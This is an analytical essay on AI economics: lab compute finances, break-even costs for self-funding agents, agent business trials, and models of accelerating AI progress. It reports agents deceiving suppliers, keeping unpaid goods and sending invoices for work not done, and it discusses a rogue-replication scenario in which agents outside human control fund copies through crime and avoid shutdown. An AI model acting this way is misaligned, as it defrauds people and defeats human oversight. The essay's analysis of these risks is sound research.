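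If revenue stopped growing, the company would be about $25 billion short in that year. It could cover this from the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Payments after that are harder to cover. They average $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which would require about $175 billion of annual revenue on the same assumption about other costs. Any further compute orders by Anthropic would add to this. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it does not expect revenue to keep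 growing at comparable rates and cannot promise that it will grow at all.

Some of the commitments may be easier to end than the total suggests. Cape Fear Advisors found a 90-day notice period in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, which are worth more than $100 billion. Where such a clause lets Anthropic end a contract early, it limits the damage from a fall in sales. Under most long contracts, a company must keep paying even if it loses customers.

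If Anthropic spent all the proceeds of its share sale on compute within a year, it would add about $20 billion a quarter to the third quarter's $9.3 billion. It could then buy three times as much compute as before, but the gain from its own earnings would still be 0.94.

Payments between AI companies and their suppliers make it hard to separate earnings from outside finance, because some suppliers are also investors. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of the $34 billion of costs in an OpenAI income statement went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Amazon, which sells compute to Anthropic and holds shares in it, reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from those shares. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the supplier's chips, the lab's compute grows, but no customer has paid for it. The investment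 should count as outside finance even if the supplier records the money as sales a few months later.

### Does compute cause revenue? OpenAI's chart

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the case that compute drives revenue by setting two series side by side in January 2026:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
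| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Friar wrote that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. If she is right, 1 percent more compute brings in roughly 1 percent more revenue, and OpenAI can plan its sales by deciding how much data centre capacity to add.

But we would expect this pattern even if compute didn't cause revenue, because income pays for compute and investors provide more money when sales are rising. If a company always spent 80 percent of its revenue on compute, and its revenue tripled each year because its product was becoming better known, its compute would triple each year too. Yet doubling its spending on compute might bring in no extra customers.

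Other factors may also have driven both revenue and compute. From 2023 to 2025 OpenAI improved its algorithms, released new products and gained users new to chatbots. These changes raised revenue and also made it reasonable to buy more compute. Three data points are too few to separate these effects statistically, and any two quantities that triple every year will match this closely.

The chart also combines compute that has very different effects on sales. Some of it serves paying customers, some serves people who use ChatGPT for free, and some trains models that will go on sale later. A gigawatt for paying customers brings in money at once, but only if they are waiting for it. A gigawatt for training could bring in a great deal or be wasted on a model that nobody prefers to a rival's.

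There is good evidence that a shortage of compute sometimes holds back revenue. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay a premium for $5 billion of short-term compute if its existing chips could have done the work. When a company is short of compute, Friar's argument is right for the next batch of chips, but it may not hold for the next tenfold increase, because the shortage may end first.

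OpenAI's results in 2026 suggest that it may not hold. The company's planned spending on compute tripled to $50 billion. Fortune reported in December 2026 that annualised revenue had risen about two and a half times, to $50 billion, and that at the end of November it was roughly the same as two months earlier. This is weak evidence against a causal link, since some of the new compute may not have been working yet and some was training future models. But it shows that tripling the compute budget does not guarantee that revenue triples in the same year.

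OpenAI was still losing money in the third quarter, when it took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its same-quarter gain was about 0.13 if it spent a quarter of its $50 billion compute budget in those three months, and 0.27 if it spent $15 billion. Anthropic's comparable figure, also adjusted, was 1.25. OpenAI's customers were therefore paying for only a small part of its compute, and outside finance or savings had to cover the rest. As with Anthropic, this calculation leaves out the future value of training, which could be large for a company investing heavily in its next models.

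OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently, so their reported revenues are not directly comparable. In September 2026 a figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue circulated widely. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) explained that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Counting them in full raises OpenAI's revenue per dollar of compute by 40 percent without changing how much money it has to spend.

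A better test of the causal claim would use compute that arrived late for reasons unrelated to demand. If a missing gas pipeline delays a data centre by a year, and the company's sales then fall below its forecast while rivals with enough compute meet theirs, the shortfall is an estimate of what the delayed compute would have earned. A lab could also raise usage limits for a random group of customers and measure how much more they buy. This would cleanly measure the value of compute that serves customers, but not the value of compute used for training.

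#### When revenue grows faster than compute

Revenue equals compute multiplied by revenue per unit of compute. OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, so nearly all its revenue growth came with more compute. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while its compute spending grew less than fivefold, so its revenue per dollar of compute rose by a factor of two and a half.

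A forecast in which revenue keeps growing faster than compute assumes that revenue per unit of compute rises every year. If revenue triples annually and compute only doubles, each unit of compute has to earn 1.5 times as much as the year before, and after five years 7.6 times as much as at the start. Some ways of achieving this have limits. A company whose chips are busy half the time can at most double their output by filling the idle hours. One that uses half its compute for training can at most double the share that serves customers, and would then have no compute left to train new models.

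Better algorithms can keep raising the number of tokens that each chip produces, but competitors have similar algorithms and may pass the savings on in lower prices. A better model can sell for a higher price if rivals don't soon match it. Cheaper chips raise revenue per dollar of compute but not revenue per operation. Anyone who predicts that an AI company's revenue will outgrow its compute for several years needs to explain which of these will cause it, and why the company won't lose the gain to competition. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than its revenue, by 77 percent compared with 47 percent.

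## Worked estimate: an AI agent that must pay for its own computing

An AI agent with no investors cannot lose money for long. A company such as Anthropic can cover a bad quarter from its savings, but an agent that starts with a few hundred dollars may be able to pay for only a few days of compute.

Its break-even condition is easiest to write for one attempt at one task:

*p* × *s* × (1 − *f*) = *c* + *k* + *i*

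- *p* is the price a customer pays for a finished job.
- *s* is the share of attempts that succeed.
- *f* is the share of the price that goes on fees and taxes.
- *c* is the compute for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds.
- *k* is the cost of checking the result.
- *i* is the attempt's share of the compute the agent uses while it looks for customers or waits for work.

Suppose a bug-fixing agent charges $50 per fix, fixes 60 percent of the bugs it tries, and loses 10 percent of the price to fees. It earns an average of $27 per attempt. Each attempt costs $17.50 in compute, including $3.50 for idle time, plus $6 for checking. After paying for checking, the agent has $21 to replace the $17.50 it spent on compute, a gain of 1.2. It breaks even at a success rate of about 52 percent. At 50 percent, the gain is 0.94 and the agent loses money on the average attempt.

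If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs 1 ÷ *s* attempts on average, and the price has to cover all of them. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that failed because it cannot open the client's files will keep failing, so retrying often costs more than the formula implies.

### Why long tasks cost so much

In software work, at least, agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures an agent by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested that METR's data fit a constant failure rate per hour of work, like radioactive decay. With a horizon of *H* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

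*s* = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

An agent with a one-hour horizon completes a two-hour task 25 percent of the time and a four-hour task 6 percent of the time. The cost of paying a person to do a task rises in proportion to the task's length, but the agent's cost rises exponentially because it needs many more attempts.

Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that the failure rate may fall as the work goes on, so that an agent which survives the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next. The formula becomes

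*s* = 0.5^((*t*/*H*)^*κ*)

where *κ* is 1 for a constant failure rate and smaller for one that declines. Hamilton's estimates are 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The two curves fit the data about equally well and differ mainly on very long tasks, where METR has few measurements. Ord thinks that Hamilton is probably right.

In a cost model from early 2026, each step the agent takes costs 22 cents and 80 steps replace an hour of human work, so compute costs $17.60 per hour of human work replaced. A task that takes a person a 40-hour week at $150 an hour costs $6,000 in human labor. The agent's compute for one attempt at the same task costs $704. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, a human reviewer adds $1,200 per attempt.

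For an agent with a five-hour horizon and a *κ* of 0.7, *t*/*H* is 8, and 8 to the power 0.7 is 4.29. The chance of success is 0.5 to the power 4.29, or about 5 percent. The agent therefore needs 19.5 attempts on average, which cost $13,700 in compute and $23,400 in checking. The same calculation for other horizons gives:

| Time horizon | Attempts, constant failure rate | Total cost | Attempts, declining failure rate | Total cost |
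|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 256 | $487,000 | 19.5 | $37,200 |
| 10 hours | 16 | $30,500 | 6.2 | $11,900 |
| 20 hours | 4 | $7,600 | 3.1 | $5,900 |
| 40 hours | 2 | $3,800 | 2 | $3,800 |

The best agents in early 2026 had horizons of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months, and at that rate would reach about 13 hours by December. At 20 hours the result depends on the curve, since the agent is slightly cheaper than the person if its failure rate declines and more expensive if it doesn't.

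Checking costs more than compute in every row. Even with free compute, the agent with a ten-hour horizon would cost more than the person, because checking its 6.2 attempts costs $7,500. When a check costs a fifth of the human price, the agent has to succeed at least one time in five to match that price, however cheap its compute is. This favours work that a computer can check, such as code that comes with tests.

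Dividing the work also lowers the cost. Suppose the agent with the ten-hour horizon does the task as five eight-hour pieces, and the reviewer checks each piece before the next begins. The total falls from $11,900 to about $3,400, because a failure now wastes a day's work instead of a week's. Even with the five-hour-horizon agent, the total would be only $5,000. These savings depend on the checks. If five fresh agents each did one piece with no checks or retries, all five would succeed only 5 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for one agent doing the whole task. This is because the failure rate declines as an agent works, so each fresh agent has to get through the riskier early hours again.

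Agents could save more by checking one another's work, but they may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and, for this reason, its AI checker catches only 45 percent of the failures. About a third of the work that reaches clients will then be bad. Under the same cost model, such a pair with a 40-hour horizon could still earn $2 million to $3 million a year.

That result is suspect because it assumes a steady set of clients who pay human rates and tolerate a lot of bad work. The pair also has to find those clients. If setting up the business is a 160-hour task, one attempt succeeds 16 percent of the time. Ten attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 83 percent, but only if their outcomes are independent.

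### What agents earn from freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether agents can do work that people have already paid for. It covers 240 projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project price was $200 and the average about $633. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

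When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) puts the best rate in July 2026 at 16.1 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

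The index's "dollars earned" measure adds up the prices of the successful projects without deducting compute. We can roughly estimate compute costs from the spending limits, which were $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. If success is equally likely on cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would earn 15.8 percent of $633, or $100, per attempt, and would lose money if it spent the full $150 each time. Opus 4.8 would earn $53, leaving only $3 for fees or checking if it spent its full $50. Actual spending was lower, since the testers set the limits so that most projects would finish within them.

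An agent could do better than these averages by bidding only on jobs in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, where early successes were concentrated. But other agents would bid on those jobs too, and the $633 is what people charged before they had to compete with agents.

The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer, so the failure curves from software tasks fit this work poorly. An agent should probably choose freelance jobs more by type of work than by length.

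The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which would make checking much cheaper. The AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25 percent. At best, it accepted every project that people did and caught 88 percent of the failures. Even then, it would have let through nearly two bad projects for every good one, because GPT-5.5 failed so often. A checker can therefore be useless for an unreliable agent even if it would be adequate for a reliable one.

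Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. The index excludes work involving direct contact with clients, so it leaves out winning the job, agreeing on what the client wants and getting paid.

### What happens when agents run a business

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic charged the agent by the hour for human labour and told it it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second phase used newer models and better tools, including one that showed Claudius what it had paid for its stock. By December 2025 the business had expanded to New York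 and London, and loss-making weeks had become rare.

Anthropic's account lists no charge for compute, so the shop's profit overstates what was available to reinvest. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", and the profit figure leaves out the compute they wasted. The chief executive was also a weak check on spending. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers.

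Andon Labs also has a simulated version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers by email, some of them dishonest, and deal with late deliveries and refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515. In the newest round, from September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

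The 31-fold return on $500 may not count the cost of compute, the agent's main input. According to a secondary summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's instructions include a charge of $100 per million output tokens, and a run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, so compute would cost $6,000 to $10,000. If the final balance already includes this charge, Astra made a profit of $15,015. If it does not, the profit falls to between about $5,000 and $9,000, and Opus 5.5 could make a loss. Some of the simulated income would also be hard to earn in reality, because all three models in the September round deceived suppliers and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for.

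Agents have done much worse with real customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) described a trial that gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned any revenue. One agent sent strangers $12,431 of invoices for work it had not done, and the researchers voided them. Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours.

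Bottleneck Labs counted compute as a loss, and it was by far the largest cost. The agents started with $2,100 between them and spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on running the models. In total they lost all their money and ran up another $1,060 in bills, while the purchases alone would have been a loss of 17 percent. At the average rate of $5.60 an hour, an agent that had to pay its own compute bill would have run out of money in a little over two days, even if it bought nothing else.

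Andon Labs began a similar trial on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business called Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and one selling funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503.

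Those losses probably leave out most of the compute. Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, so everything else accounted for only $24 of its average loss. At the hourly rate in the Bottleneck trial, 77 hours of compute would have cost about $430.

Three days is very little time for a new business to find customers, and Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages, so these trials can't show what an agent would earn after six months. But an agent that pays for its own computing would have to cover that cost until then, which comes to about $24,500 at $5.60 an hour.

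### Could self-supporting agents multiply?

An agent with a gain above one could spend the surplus on running more copies of itself. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered what would happen if agents outside human control did this, with part of their income coming from crime. It saw no decisive barrier to agents paying for many copies of themselves. The recent trials do not refute this conclusion, because it concerned what might become possible for agents more capable than those of 2024. The trials do suggest that earning the first income is harder than buying compute with it.

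An agent that runs its own copy of a large model may also be unable to start small. A 10-terabyte model needs about 160 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $376 an hour at the March 2026 price for one-year contracts. The $300 that each agent received from Bottleneck Labs would last 48 minutes. The same chips can serve many copies at once, but the agent would need enough paid work to keep them busy. It could avoid this cost by buying access to a model from an AI company, but the company could then cut it off.

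Critics of the replication scenario argue that larger operations are easier to find. In the gain calculation, compute that the authorities shut down counts as wear. An operation with a gain of 1.2 a month before such losses stops growing when it loses 17 percent of its compute a month. If the share lost rises with the operation's size, it limits how large the operation can get. Critics also think governments could block payments for compute more easily than stop the crimes that raise the money.

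Defenders reply that chips are spread across many countries and that some firms rent them out while asking customers few questions. An operation could also split into many separate groups, so that finding one would not expose the rest. But some people who expect such agents to be hard to eliminate still think governments could keep them from using most of the world's chips. The disagreement is therefore largely about how low the limit on the agents' computing power would be.

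Another objection is that these agents would fall behind AI companies, which have far more compute for improving their models. Falling behind could also ruin them financially, because an agent with an unchanged model earns less per job each year. If its income per job fell to a fifth in a year while each dollar bought 49 percent more compute, a gain of 2 would drop to about 0.6. This assumes that other costs fell in proportion to income and that the agent found no way to use less compute per job.

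Defenders of the scenario answer that the gap matters less if AI companies slow down. A coordinated pause would give the agents time to catch up and stop new models from undercutting their prices. Critics respond that governments able to enforce such a pause could restrict the agents' compute too. Defenders accept that this would reduce the risk, but they think cutting off scattered agents could be considerably harder than slowing down a few large companies whose staff and data centres are easy to find.

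## Testing whether growth will speed up

A loop in which machines design better machines speeds up only if it is strong enough. In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His argument is a reason to expect a loop, but if each improvement is harder to find than the last, better machines could still take longer and longer to produce their successors.

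People often write Good's idea as an equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, *k* sets the pace, and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own improvement. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *kA*^(*r* − 1). As *A* rises, the growth rate falls if *r* is below one, stays the same if *r* is one, and rises if *r* is above one. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before:

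| *r* | First four doublings, in years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Capability doubles every year |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Capability becomes infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | Capability becomes infinite after 2 years |

No real system can become infinitely capable. Ord objects that the equation ignores the minimum time a cycle takes. *r* would also fall as AI approached physical limits. The equation can still help estimate whether the next doubling is likely to be faster or slower than the last.

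Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a small example of where *r* comes from. In it, a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress is slowing, and *r* is about 0.4. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the next one takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each doubling is then faster than the last, *r* is about 1.4, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

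Research gets harder in both cases. Progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling of software grows more slowly than the number of researchers, which doubles each time. Forethought measures this with the *return to research*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one, and the dividing line is again one.

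Growth that is slowing can still be very fast for a while. If software's first doubling takes a month and the return to research is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### When several loops run at once

A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps, and the strengths of parallel loops add up. For example, if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms speeds up the search for new ones by 0.4 percent through more capable AI and by another 0.3 percent directly, the total strength is 0.7 and growth fades.

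This simple sum works when only one thing is accumulating. A company that reinvests its revenue accumulates both better software and more compute, and each helps the other grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a table of elasticities, which shows how strongly each stock speeds up its own growth and that of every other stock. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of these effects, is above one.

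When each of two stocks has its own loops adding up to less than one, growth accelerates if the product of the cross-links is greater than the product of the two shortfalls from one. Suppose software's own loops add up to 0.6 and compute's to 0.5. The shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is 0.2. Now suppose 1 percent more compute speeds up software progress by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent better software speeds up the growth of compute by 0.5 percent. The product of these cross-links is 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so growth accelerates, although neither stock's own loops would be enough to cause this. If the cross-links were 0.4 each, their product would be 0.16 and growth would slow.

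Someone who tests the software loop and the money loop separately could therefore find each too weak to speed up growth on its own, and miss an acceleration that they would produce together.

### How much automation would be enough

The network model by Davidson and colleagues covers a whole economy, in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if

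*f*Y + *f*S ÷ *β*S + *f*H ÷ *β*H + *f*A ÷ ((1 − *α*) × *β*A) > 1

- Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. The letters stand for producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A).
- Each *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. It is the percentage by which research effort has to rise to keep up the pace after the technology has improved by 1 percent.
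- 1 − *α* is the share of national income that goes to labour, about 60 percent.

To see where the terms come from, suppose the amount of AI work available rises by 1 percent. If AI does a tenth of hardware research, research effort rises by 0.1 percent. With a *β* of 0.2, chips eventually become 0.5 percent better, which increases AI work by half as much as the original rise. Software works the same way. AI that produces goods raises output, which pays for more chips. Better general technology also raises output, and businesses respond by investing in more equipment, which is why the last term is divided by labour's share. If these effects together increase AI work by more than 1 percent, the next round is bigger than the last.

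Davidson and colleagues use values of 1 for *β*S, 0.2 for *β*H and 3.1 for *β*A. If AI did every task, the four terms would be 1 for production, 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.54 for other technology. Dividing one by the terms that apply gives the share of tasks AI would need to do:

| Where AI does the same share of tasks | Sum of terms | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54 | 13% |
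| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |

These thresholds are low mainly because of the figure for hardware. If chip research got harder twice as quickly, with a *β*H of 0.4, the threshold would be 20 percent everywhere and 40 percent for hardware alone. Forethought estimates the return to hardware research at about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware over a longer period. These estimates are similar to Davidson and colleagues' figure, but Forethought warns that they may be somewhat too high. Passing the threshold through better chips would also be slow, because it means waiting for the factories that make them.

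In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Full automation of software research provides most of the effect, contributing 1 to the sum in the formula, while the 5 percent elsewhere adds 0.33. If AI did only 5 percent of the work in every sector, including software, the sum would be 0.38.

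Reported automation is somewhere in between. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. If that were true of all software research, and AI did 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the sum would be 0.59. The six-year date is best read as the time by which the model must fail, because a singularity means growth to infinity in a finite time, which real delays would prevent.

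### Measuring the software loop

Nobody keeps a full record of which tasks AI does. Cunningham and colleagues start from capability scores instead, and divide the feedback into three channels:

- **Software research.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- **Money for training.** More capable AI brings in a larger budget, which buys training compute and data for a better model.
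- **Money for research.** The larger budget also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

Growth accelerates if the strengths of the three channels add up to more than one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of only the first channel, software research. That strength is the product of three numbers.

The return to research is about one, because algorithms and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. That is an elasticity of 6.5 in the units that Cunningham and colleagues use. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does.

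The remaining number is how much one more point adds to research productivity. There is almost no direct evidence on it, but we can calculate how large it would have to be for the software loop to accelerate. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is 0.15, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

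The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released its coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

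Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers, for example, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only 4 percent per point. In addition, most measures cover the tasks people do, but research depends on compute as well as labour.

Two other considerations suggest that the loop may already be accelerating. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more. If productivity doubled over the last four points, the marginal gain was 19 percent a point, above the threshold. The return to research could also be higher than one. Estimates of progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all kinds of improvement together. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall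 to about 7 percent, so the loop would already be accelerating. However, one estimate for the largest models is only 2.5-fold, which would raise the threshold to about 18 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew much faster as a result, the return would be lower.

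The estimate is therefore too uncertain to rule out an acceleration today, although the central figures are below the threshold. Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### The money loop has no estimate

Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the economic channels to future work, but their numbers show what the money loop would have to achieve.

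This estimate ignores data and assumes that money improves models only by buying training compute. A model that scores one point higher brings in a larger budget, the company buys more training compute, and the next model scores higher. With an elasticity of 6.5, the company needs about 15 percent more compute to gain another point. The gain from this route alone therefore passes one if each point of capability adds more than about 15 percent to the budget. The software loop has the same threshold because it depends on the same elasticity.

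The budget can rise more slowly if the money loop works alongside the software loop. A productivity gain of 9 percent a point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.56, leaving 0.44 for the money channels. The budget would then have to rise by about 7 percent a point. If we also count money for research, and compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, the required rise falls to about 4 percent a point. Two thirds is a plausible share because Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

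These calculations assume that a budget 1 percent larger buys 1 percent more compute. This is reasonable for one company too small to affect prices, but during a shortage the extra money might mostly raise the price of chips. A gain above one means that growth will speed up eventually, but that could take many years if the compute arrives slowly.

#### Why revenue growth does not settle it

It is tempting to divide a company's revenue growth by the improvement in its models. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so this calculation would put it above 15 percent a point unless its models had improved by more than 16 points in that time. But several things besides capability affect revenue:

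- **Time.** Customers are still learning what AI can do. Suppose models gain 12 points in a year and revenue triples, which looks like 10 percent a point. If revenue would have doubled without any new models, capability accounts for only about 3 percent.
- **Compute.** A company that is short of chips can sell more as soon as it gets them, even if its model stays the same.
- **Rivals.** A company whose model is one point better than its competitors' may take many of their customers. If every company improves by one point, most of that gain disappears.

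A lab's budget also depends on investors, who decide how much to give it partly by what they expect its future models to earn. One impressive model could therefore raise the budget far more than it raises sales. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how a lab's cost of raising money changes when its models improve. A loop that passes the test through such investment depends on investors staying confident.

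The figure for the whole economy appears to be much smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If capability rose by 30 points in that time, each point would add less than 0.03 percent to output. An AI company can grow much faster than the economy by taking a larger share of spending, but only until that share is large.

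### Would a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of them will be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

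According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. A small experiment may reveal little about what works in a large model. But OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought also argues that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by designing it better, catching bugs beforehand and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

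These replies make it plausible that progress would continue, though more slowly than one would expect from the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That would be 900 times as much thinking, but they estimate that software progress would speed up only 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8.

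They also work out the return to research under these conditions. They start with a measured figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| What the estimate takes into account | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Gains in the efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after initial training, such as better prompts | 4 |
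| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they think progress would probably accelerate at first. They give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. Progress eventually slows because software efficiency has a limit, which they guess is between a million and ten thousand trillion times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

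The result depends heavily on the second and third rows, which rely on rough judgements about how much a better model is worth. Without them, the result would be about 0.4, and progress would fade. Forethought's earlier estimate was similarly wide, at 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed hardware and 0.5 to 2 after.

The reductions from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 1.7 apply because Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed. A company that keeps spending its revenue on chips could avoid some or all of both. Without them, the return would end at about 2.8. A shortage of compute is therefore a stronger argument against a software-only explosion than against one in which companies also buy more chips. But if the loop needs those extra chips, it cannot run much faster than the company can pay for them and put them to use.

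Giving AI agents more compute for research does not always help. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but almost stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People could keep finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. This was one task, but if it is typical, a lab that spends its next billion dollars on running more AI agents for research will get much less from it than from the first billion.

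### Algorithms that only help at large scale

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate treats a better algorithm as a substitute for more compute. But some algorithms help small models only a little and large models a great deal. Gundlach and others retrained older designs with and without particular innovations to measure how much each contributed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Gundlach's team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

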